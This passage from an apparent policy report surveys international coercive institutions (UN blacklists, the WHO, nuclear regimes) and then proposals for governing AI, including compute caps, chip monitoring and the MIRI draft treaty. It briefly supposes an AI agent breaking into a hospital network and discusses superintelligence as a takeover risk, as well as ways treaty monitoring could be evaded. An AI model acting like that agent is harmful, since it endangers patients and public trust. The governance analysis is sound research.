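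These judgments left European governments unable to obey both the court and the Council. The Council gave way in stages. In December 2009 it created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who hears petitions from people on the list. A single committee member could once keep someone on the list, but since 2011, a name that the Ombudsperson recommends removing comes off after 60 days unless all fifteen members agree to keep it or one of them takes the case to the full Council. Most petitioners whose cases have ended have come off the list, including Kadi, who was removed in October 2012 after eleven years.

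The Ombudsperson is still not a court. Governments decide how much secret evidence to share with the office, which covers only the al-Qaida and Islamic State list. People on the Council's other lists, such as the North Korea list, have a weaker procedure.

### When emergency powers last

Kreuder-Sonnen classes the new laws and the blacklists as emergency powers, meaning that an organisation claims more authority than its rules normally allow, interferes with the rights of those it governs, and argues that the danger makes this necessary. In 2019 he argued that such powers tend to become permanent. His book adds that opponents can sometimes reduce them, as they did with the blacklists but not with the Council's lawmaking.

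The WHO's members expanded its formal powers after one emergency and restricted it after another. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, its regulations let it publish only what the affected state had approved. Its Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, criticised governments publicly anyway, and the organisation advised travellers to put off trips to ten areas, including Hong Kong and parts of mainland China and Canada. China objected fiercely. The disease killed 774 people before it died out, and members then wrote many of the WHO's new powers into the revised regulations of 2005. In 2009 the WHO declared swine flu a pandemic. The virus proved milder than officials had feared, critics accused the WHO of exaggerating, and members placed new restrictions on it.

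Kreuder-Sonnen's explanation, as set out in E-International Relations, is that a power survives if its supporters can persuade other governments that it is proportionate. They have to show that the danger is serious and lasting and that the measure works. Opponents do best when the measure is intrusive and violates rights that nearly everyone accepts. In 2004 terrorism still frightened governments, and Resolution 1540 intruded on states rather than directly on people. The dispute over the blacklists concerned individuals who had lost their money without a hearing, and it peaked between 2006 and 2012, when fear of terrorism had faded. The United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both powers, so the strength of the states on each side does not explain the difference.

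Access to a court might explain it instead. Kadi could sue the EU, but a state had no court in which to challenge Resolution 1373. The swine flu case is some evidence against this, because the WHO lost authority there without a court being involved. There are too few cases to distinguish between the two explanations.

Kreuder-Sonnen also thinks organisations can take emergency powers only if their strongest members at least tacitly agree, so those powers are more likely to harm weak states. He observes that hardly any organisation has written rules for emergencies, so most improvise and have no agreed point at which to stop. In *Securitization and emergency governance in global health*, Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen add that such powers make it easier to treat the next health problem as a security threat too. The simplest remedy is a time limit. Under the revised health regulations, the WHO's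 emergency advice lapses after three months unless the Director-General renews it. Resolution 1373 has no such limit and is still in force 25 years later.

### The WHO and national sovereignty

The WHO's amended health regulations do not let it order lockdowns or travel restrictions, and its emergency recommendations are still only advice. Some politicians nevertheless accuse it of taking over national sovereignty. When the United States rejected the amended regulations in July 2025, its health department claimed that they would let the WHO order both measures.

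The Pandemic Agreement explicitly denies the WHO's secretariat, including the Director-General, any authority to dictate or alter a country's laws or policies, or to require a country to turn away travellers, mandate vaccination or impose lockdowns. It will bind only states that ratify it. National and local governments imposed the lockdowns of 2020 under their own laws.

A narrower complaint is better founded. Amendments to the health regulations bind every member that does not reject them in time, so a government can take on new duties by doing nothing, perhaps without its parliament noticing. The Director-General can also declare an emergency over the objections of the affected state, which can present its case to the expert committee but cannot appeal. The travel warnings of 2003 showed that even non-binding advice can harm the places it covers. An appeal beforehand would delay warnings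 that are useful mainly because they are fast, but an independent review afterwards would have little downside. Members that still distrust the organisation can leave, as the United States did in January 2026.

### Bostrom's case for policing everyone

The WHO doesn't have the power its critics fear. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some technologies might make far greater powers necessary. He imagined that physicists had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Governments could not keep the method secret for long or confiscate all the glass, and sooner or later somebody would destroy a city.

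His hypothesis is that continued progress will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over ten years. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop every small group from committing a grave crime, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

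Deterrence fails against those few because, in the earlier calculation, their gain *G* is larger than any loss a government can threaten. The police therefore have to stop them before they act. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this, which means more than 8,000 in a world of 8 billion. If 8,000 people each had the means to destroy a city and the police stopped 99 per cent of them, 80 would still succeed. The police would have to stop about 99.99 per cent to bring the expected number of successful attacks below one.

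Bostrom imagines a form of such policing in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software would analyze the recordings, and officers would intervene when it detected something suspicious. Because one unwatched country could endanger all the others, a state that refused for privacy reasons would be "a delinquent member of the international community". An institution with power over states would then have to make it comply.

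He does not claim that the hypothesis is true or that such a system would be desirable on balance. He warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative, and that even a surveillance system kept in reserve would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent parties to give permission before anyone can use the system, which would help with the question of review. But he writes that, as far as this argument goes, a single dominant superpower could impose the whole scheme on everyone else, which would fail nearly all of the six questions.

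*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. This doesn't quite answer Bostrom's argument, which needs only a few. A better reply is that no known weapon is as easy to make as the one in his story. A nuclear bomb still requires fissile material, and making a dangerous virus may require ordering DNA from a company. A body can monitor chokepoints like these and leave most people alone. Bostrom himself proposes background checks in some laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers.

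False alarms are another difficulty. If the system wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, that would be 8 million innocent people, or a thousand for each real attacker.

### The libertarian objection

Libertarians doubt that anyone could keep such a system within bounds. In The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, Max Borders argues that nobody regulates the regulators, and that states have killed far more people than individuals or companies have. On this view, officials gain power by promising safety and then use that power to gain more.

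He is right about the killing, and the governments that used Resolution 1373 against their opponents are a good example of using safety as a pretext. But his essay begins with a biologist preparing a deadly bacterium in a garage, and he says little about how to stop such a person. He recommends practicing morality, which he concedes can only reduce the danger. He also relies on the claim that officially funded research probably caused COVID-19, which investigators have not established. His objection is much stronger against a police force that watches everybody than against an inspector who counts fuel assemblies under a treaty that the host state can leave.

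### Dahl on leaving it to experts

In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture he gave in Chile, the American political scientist Robert Dahl (1985) discussed the idea that experts might govern such technical matters more safely than politicians. He called this guardianship, after the philosopher-rulers in Plato's *Republic*, and chose nuclear weapons as the hardest case for a believer in democracy. He didn't think democracy was handling them well. In a 1953 essay quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), he called it a "plain statement of fact" that democratic processes did not work effectively for atomic energy policy.

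Guardians would need moral judgement, technical knowledge and the will to serve the public, and Dahl doubted they would have any of these. A missile engineer has no special competence to judge the moral question of whether a country may threaten to kill millions of civilians to prevent a war. The experts had also made serious technical mistakes. American planners put several warheads on each missile, although critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same, and the planners later wanted to go back to one. An official who had looked after the president's case of nuclear launch codes wrote that no president he knew of was kept up to date on its contents.

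Dahl's most interesting argument concerns risk. Suppose one strategy will probably prevent nuclear war, but if war comes it will kill everyone in the country. Another is less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill only a quarter of the people. To add some invented numbers, let the chance of war be 5 per cent under the first strategy and 20 per cent under the second. The expected share of people killed is then the same:

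0.05 × 1 = 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05

Someone whose priority is avoiding war will choose the first strategy, and someone whose priority is the country's survival will choose the second. Experts can help estimate the probabilities, but they have no better claim than anyone else to decide between the two.

His point about consent applies to international bodies. People can take back power they delegate, but they could recover power given to guardians only by revolution. By that distinction, the IAEA's inspectors are not guardians, however expert they are, because governments can change their mandate. An agency with a permanent mandate that its members could not amend would be much closer to guardianship.

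National control of nuclear weapons is not very democratic either. In every nuclear-armed state for which there is information, the executive decides whether to launch, and usually that means one person. Sterre van Buuren, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), argues that some of this is avoidable. A president needs to act within minutes only when answering an attack already on its way. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union attacked Europe, which is enough time to consult others. Other parts of the problem are unavoidable, because voters cannot reverse a launch and the people it would kill abroad have no vote. Someone who objects that an international body would take nuclear decisions away from the people should therefore compare it with a president who can decide alone.

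### Deudney's alternative to a world state

If nuclear weapons make separate sovereign states too dangerous, one solution is a world government with a monopoly of force. Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, contrasts this with the approach of the American theorist Daniel Deudney, who wants states to bind one another through powerful arms control institutions, with no ruler above them. Under Deudney's approach, as Jebari and Adler (2025) describe it in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, states would dismantle many of their weapons, keep the parts of the remaining weapons apart, and slow down the steps needed to use them. Using a weapon would require the agreement of several separate authorities.

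Suppose three authorities each hold a key to the weapons, and all three must agree before the weapons are used. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of agreeing to a use it should have refused, the chance that all three do so is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. But if each also has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing when action is needed, the chance that at least one blocks it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. Requiring unanimity therefore suits weapons, where wrongly doing nothing is usually safer than wrongly acting, but it suits enforcement much less well, as the veto in the Security Council shows.

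Jebari and Adler think that a world state and a looser union would reduce the risk of human extinction in much the same way, by making war and arms races between great powers less likely. But the two arrangements would differ greatly in accountability, because a state that dislikes a treaty can try to renegotiate it or leave, while the citizens of an oppressive world state would have no other country to flee to.

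Deudney's approach has some support from experience. Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants without a higher authority, and the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles by treaty. But Argentina and Brazil had already stopped expecting to fight, and the superpower treaties lasted only as long as both governments wanted them. A country could also seize the weapons stored on its soil, just as the American consultants of 1946 recognised that it could seize atomic plants. The scheme also restrains governments, so it would do little about the lone attacker who worries Bostrom.

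### Harsh laws behind mild treaties

International bodies rarely punish individuals themselves, but oblige states to do it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and only a tiny staff, yet it requires its members to prevent anyone on their territory from making biological weapons. The British law that implements it allows life imprisonment. The Chemical Weapons Convention likewise requires every member to make the treaty's prohibitions part of its criminal law.

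An American case, in which the OPCW had no part, shows how far this can reach. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had got her friend pregnant. She spread toxic chemicals on the car, letterbox and door handle of the friend, who suffered a burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison. In 2014 the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction, holding that Congress had not meant the law to cover such a crime.

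Bond had a lawyer and could appeal to judges who were prepared to rule against the government. In a country without independent courts, the same treaty obligation could put someone in prison for life with no real chance to object, even though the international body had only asked for a law. A designer therefore has to apply the six questions to the national authorities as well. Resolution 1373, for example, told every government to punish terrorists but let each one decide who counted as a terrorist. A treaty that tells states to punish people can also require them to define the offence narrowly, hold a fair trial and allow an appeal.

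## AI bodies that exist and bodies that have been proposed

By late 2026 governments had created several international forums for AI, but none could compel a state or a company to do anything. The forums publish reports, compare test methods and arrange meetings. Individual governments and the European Union hold the coercive power over AI. They answer to their own courts and voters, but not to most of the people abroad whom their decisions affect.

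### Reports, meetings and shared tests

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary of the evidence, without telling governments what to do. They cannot enter a laboratory or demand a company's data, and their mandate excludes military AI. When the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. At the Global Dialogue, which cannot make binding decisions, governments and companies discuss the panel's findings. Governments scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026.

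The panel resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which many people had suggested copying. Maas and Villalobos (2023) review such suggestions in *International AI Institutions* and report two doubts about the comparison. First, scientists had carried out international climate assessments for almost two decades before governments created the IPCC, whereas AI researchers still disagree about some of the basic risks. Second, climate scientists can measure the air themselves, but companies hold much of the evidence about AI and restrict access to it. The second doubt applies strongly to this panel because it can only ask for that evidence.

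National AI institutes work more directly with the technology. Nine countries and the EU belong to a network, launched in November 2024, that develops common ways to test advanced models. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China. Each institute gets its powers from its own government, and most institutes test only what companies choose to show them. The network has no authority over its members or the companies.

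### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After President Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which was due to meet by November. The two governments also agreed on a communication channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". It was unclear which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other.

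The Trump administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence." Researchers use "superintelligence" only for an AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task. In its statement, China called the talks an AI dialogue.

A channel of this kind can be useful without coercion. Suppose an AI agent developed in one country breaks into a hospital network in the other. Both governments would usually want a quick message to get through explaining that it was an accident and not an attack. But if they never agree on what counts as an incident, either government can keep quiet about one without breaking a promise.

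Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. But according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), they issued a written declaration with the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, the same day, stating that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

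Without a text, it is hard to say what the two leaders agreed. Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement. A drone that picks its own target during an operation that a general has approved would violate the broadest wording but perhaps not the narrowest. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had reached a smaller understanding that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published it.

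The difference between those versions already matters to the armed forces. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that the American Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless someone defines which decisions must remain with humans, commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

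### Coercion by Brussels and Washington

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. Companies must document these models, and companies with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce severe risks. The law presumes that a model falls under the stricter rules if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs.

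The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order the company to fix a problem. If that fails, it can restrict the model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. This caps *L* in the deterrence calculation, so a fine alone would not deter that company if it expected to gain more than €600 million by breaking the rules. Losing the European market would usually cost it far more than the fine. The company can take the Commission to the EU's courts, which can cancel or reduce a fine.

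The United States used a blunter method in June 2026. Anthropic, an American AI company, had held back its Mythos model from wide release in April because it was so good at cyberattacks, and then released a scaled-back version called Fable 5. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, writes that the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, which forced Anthropic to disable them. The company presumably could not tell quickly which users were foreign. Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and he cites the episode to argue that such measures fall far short.

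Both cases are coercion, but neither is centralised, because no international body made the decision. They differ most in how the people affected can respond. A company that the Commission penalises can appeal to a court, and the law sets out its duties in advance. American law exempts most export control decisions from the usual court review. A foreign hospital or bank that relied on Fable 5 could not contest the decision, and its government had no vote on it.

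The US government also controls access to the hardware. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations can rent in overseas data centres. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence is the H200, which The Straits Times describes as second-tier. Bessent saw few Chinese orders for it, because China is trying to make its own chips. Withholding a scarce input gives buyers a reason to find an alternative, as it did with the nuclear suppliers.

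### From scientific advice to inspection

Maas and Villalobos sorted 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models. The table lists a familiar example of each model and the power such bodies usually have.

| Model | What the body would do | A familiar example | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Assess the evidence | IPCC | None |
| Political consensus and norms | Host talks and agree informal rules | G7 | None |
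| Coordination of policy | Align national regulations | International Civil Aviation Organization | Little; states apply the rules |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Inspect, and act on violations | IAEA, OPCW | Inspection and limited penalties |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Give warnings and coordinate help | WHO | It can declare an emergency, but only advise on the response |
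| Joint research | Run a shared laboratory | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | None over outsiders |
| Distribution of benefits or access | Share technology or money | The Montreal Protocol's fund | It can withhold what it distributes |

A body can combine several of these, as the IAEA does by both promoting and inspecting nuclear power. Combining them can also change how coercive a model is. A joint laboratory like CERN coerces nobody, but if governments banned the same research everywhere else, the laboratory would become much like the Atomic Development Authority that the American consultants proposed in 1946.

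The best-known proposal for an enforcement body came from the AI industry. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of OpenAI's founders, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. The agency would cover only projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect their systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and limit how widely they released a model. Companies could start by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily. The founders wanted the agency to stick to existential risk and leave governments to decide matters such as what an AI may say.

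Their agency would be stronger than the IAEA, whose safeguards inspectors cannot limit how many reactors a power company operates. An agency that could limit the release of a model would be closer to a licensing authority, and it would need a way to enforce a refusal. The founders did not say what would happen to a government that ignored the agency's decision.

In June 2026 Uppsala University (2026) proposed an inspectorate modelled on the OPCW instead, mainly because the chemical industry takes part in that system. The inspectorate would first monitor remotely, using data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and information that companies volunteer. The proposal is also meant to avoid two of the OPCW's difficulties. The OPCW limits most staff to seven years, so it loses experienced people. Its inspection rules date from the 1990s and still largely work because chemical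 weapons have changed little, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so an AI inspectorate would have to revise its rules constantly.

Other prominent calls for governing AI leave open what powers an international body should have. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, asked in September for binding rules and independent verification, according to Kumari, in *UN rights chief warns unchecked AI can pose 'existential risk' to humanity*. In the same month Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, published *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), which argues that AI needs governing, as nuclear weapons and infectious diseases did. The Elders, a group of former leaders that includes Robinson, then urged the United States and China to start negotiating common safety standards, and stressed that the goal was "not to slow progress".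 In November Robinson went further, saying in The Journal's *Mary Robinson says AI has 'gone far enough'* that she wants to "pause it definitely".

### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

The most detailed proposal is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like today's methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from becoming more capable, perhaps for decades, while letting people keep using existing systems. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

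The draft limits the computation used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
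| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exemptions for work such as self-driving cars and medicine |
| Further training of older models with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Allowed only in declared, monitored buildings |

The ban applies to training that uses more than a tenth of the computation that puts a model in the EU's stricter class. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times the permitted amount.

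The limit on chips backs up the limit on training. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At full speed they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week:

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds

Reaching 10²⁴ would take a hundred times as long, or about two years if the chips ran at full speed, which they rarely do. Training a banned model on a small, undeclared cluster would therefore be very slow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would have to declare anything.

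Better training methods would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²² FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Governments would punish people who did banned research, interview experts who used to work in the field, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 researchers, which they think is few enough to track.

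A small Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the system by consensus. It could appoint and recall the director-general of a technical body. In an emergency, the director-general could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

Any member could request a challenge inspection, and the accused state would have 24 hours to open the site. The draft takes the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspections go ahead by default, but it would require the Council to approve each one by consensus. Nothing in the relevant articles excludes an accused member from the vote, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. To detect violations, each would still have its own spies and satellites, routine inspections of declared data centres, and whistleblowers, to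 whom the treaty promises asylum.

If the Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make a state give up chips, or call for sanctions. The draft also lists devices that would let the Council switch chips off remotely if it could not verify how their owners were using them. This would be unusually direct centralised coercion, because no government would need to send troops or customs officers.

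The treaty leaves the harshest measures to individual members. If there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence, any member may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The treaty describes these as a last resort, requires a public explanation, and forbids using them to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

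The attacker would not have to prove what a developer intended. The draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, just as the 1946 plan would have treated any private uranium mine as a violation. The rule would also apply to states that never joined the treaty, although a treaty cannot take away their rights. The draft relies on the right of self-defence, but many governments dispute that this right covers an attack meant to prevent a distant danger.

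To leave the treaty, a state would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment before it left. That would close the loophole that let North Korea leave the NPT with its plutonium. But two governments could amend the treaty for everyone, because amendments would take effect once the Council agreed.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is worse, because as few as one to ten people could control the first superintelligence and might then hold unrivalled power. They also suggest narrow mandates, openness and multilateral control as safeguards. Their comparison is reasonable for a reader who expects superintelligence soon and thinks someone could control it. It is less reassuring for a state outside the Council, because its disputes would go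 to two governments rather than a court.

### A ban without a new international police force

Miotti proposes the same ban with a much simpler structure. The United States would first prohibit superintelligence at home and then seek an international agreement under which each country would stop its own developers. If anyone outside the agreement tried to build it, the members could respond with export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence. He mentions possible "intervention" but does not set out an inspectorate, a voting rule or a clause on military force. His article appeared in the magazine Persuasion, and some aggregators wrongly credit it to the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who writes a column there.

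Miotti thinks members could detect cheating because the industry has so few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines for producing them, and Nvidia designs most of them. Large data centres also show up in satellite images, and the Federation of American Scientists used free ones to follow the construction of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Miotti expects this advantage to last only a few years, as chips and methods improve.

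Under the ban, a group of states would use coercion, much as the nuclear exporters do. Miotti argues that no country has an interest in anyone developing a technology that could overpower any government. Few governments would need deterring if they all believed that, but Trump said after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins".

### The objections

In June 2023, Afina and Lewis rejected the comparison with the IAEA in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by Chatham House, a British research institute. They argued that a bomb needs rare materials that leave measurable traces, whereas AI is mainly software that has countless ordinary uses and can be copied. Open release makes it even harder to contain. They also saw no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, and worried that talk of one distracted governments from existing harms, such as those to ethnic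 minorities.

They are right about models that are already public. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models, as of mid-2025, that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and concede that nobody can stop people from using the ones that developers have released openly. The objection is weaker for future models as long as training them requires large data centres, which inspectors can find and enter. The evidence of danger has also grown since 2023. A company's decision to hold back a model because it was good at cyberattacks shows that a serious risk is no longer hypothetical, though it does not show that AI could end civilisation.

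One alternative that Afina and Lewis preferred was an international panel on AI like the IPCC, and the UN has since created one. Another was a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, with audits and staged release. Such a regulator would have coercive power, since a drug regulator can forbid a company to sell its product, but it would be a national body under national courts.

The American government objects to international control on principle. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. He is more open to a deal with China alone. According to Frudd, he spoke of "joint guardrails" after Shenzhen and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not regulations that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". This leaves room for a bilateral agreement with a few rules, but little room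 for a body with its own inspectors and powers over American companies.

China's government has been friendlier to international institutions. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with an emphasis on sharing the technology. But Beijing too has rejected a slowdown. It has reason to be wary, since Trump describes China as second in the race and American controls keep the best chips from it. Beijing might see a halt now as a way to keep the United States ahead, as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan in 1946. American critics can make the opposite complaint, because Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up the American lead. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

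## Working through the design of an international AI body

A country that pauses alone gives up its lead, so the most likely first job for an international AI body is to hold the United States and China to the same limit. Suppose governments agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the ceiling proposed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). This limit is strict, since OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice as much compute to train, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals with ceilings from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

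### Why the agreement would control chips

The agreement has to stop dangerous models from being trained, because it could do little about them afterwards. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly released models take up about a terabyte, which fits on one disk, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Inspectors could not deal with a model as they can with enriched uranium, which they can dilute or take away.

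Training takes thousands of advanced chips, which come from very few suppliers. Belfield found that each type of equipment on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory these chips use.

This chokepoint is already weakening. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months before American prosecutors broke it up. At roughly $31,000 each, that is around 5,000 chips. Developers are also learning to split a training run between distant sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are small by current standards, but they show why a rule that covers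 only large sites may not last.

### How quickly the limit would go out of date

Better methods let developers reach the same level of ability with less computation each year. If the amount they need falls by a factor *r* every year, a limit meant to block the same abilities must fall after *t* years to

10²⁵ ÷ *r*^*t*

The table shows the result after three years. The last column gives how many H100 chips it would take to reach the limit in 100 days if each ran at 40 per cent of its full speed.

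| Yearly fall in computation needed | Cut after three years | New limit (FLOP) | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10²⁵ | About 2,900 |
| Threefold | 27-fold | 3.7 × 10²³ | About 107 |
| Sixfold | 216-fold | 4.6 × 10²² | About 13 |
| Sixtyfold | 216,000-fold | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | Less than one |

Researchers disagree about the rate of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of 2.83-fold a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer one of about sixfold. Barnett gives a range from threefold to sixtyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that models trained on the same budget gain between 0.1 and 1.6 units a year on its capability scale, with a median estimate of around 0.4.

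A small cheat might not get the full gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that much of the measured improvement may come from the growth of training runs themselves. If so, efficiency would improve more slowly on a hundred hidden chips than in a giant data centre, and a ban on giant runs might slow the decline. But chips keep getting cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that computation per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year over the long run. Combined with the threefold estimate, that would cut the price of a cheat's chips from about $90 million today to about $1 million in three years.

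Governments could slow the decline by restricting research into more efficient training, as the MIRI draft does. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors read all the code for declared training runs and look for forbidden methods. This would work on companies that declare their runs, but would do little about a researcher who tries out an idea on a few machines at home.

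### Who would lower it

Few treaties could change their limits this fast. An amendment to enlarge the IAEA's Board has been waiting for enough acceptances since 1999. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to review the limit, guided by a broad set of tests. The panel would lower the limit when a new model matched an older one's results with less computation. They also want a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

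If the United States and China must both approve the panel's figure, as in the MIRI draft, either can stop the limit from falling as methods improve. The treaty could instead reverse the vote, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for challenge inspections, so that the new figure takes effect unless both governments reject it. Either government could then keep the limit falling, and the one that was behind might do so to hold back the leader, so the treaty should also cap each year's cut. A cap of sixfold would be enough for the middle of the range of estimates, but not for a sixtyfold fall.

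Two governments could act quickly, but the agreement also depends on countries that supply chips and the machines to make them. The Netherlands and South Korea would have more reason to enforce export rules if they had a vote on them. Taiwan is harder to include, because China would not accept it as a member state. Taiwan is also outside the NPT, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear plants under an arrangement with the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

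### What inspectors could do in 2026

Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring and controlling chips and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. The table uses his ratings, except for whistleblowers, which he did not rate. "Near-term" means that a method still needs engineering work but no scientific breakthrough.

| Method | What it can show | State in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
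| Data-centre inspection | Which chips are there and whether they are on | Usable now | Needs many staff and gives no continuous view |
| Chip registry | Who holds each chip, from factory to scrapyard | Near-term; customs data are usable now | Chips sold before it began |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware is still research | An owner can disconnect the chip |
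| On-chip reporting | How many calculations a chip has done | Research | An owner may alter the count |
| Cryptographic proof of training | That a company trained a model in the way it declared | Research | Covers only declared runs |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites and plans | Needs laws, not new technology | Speaking out is dangerous in some countries |

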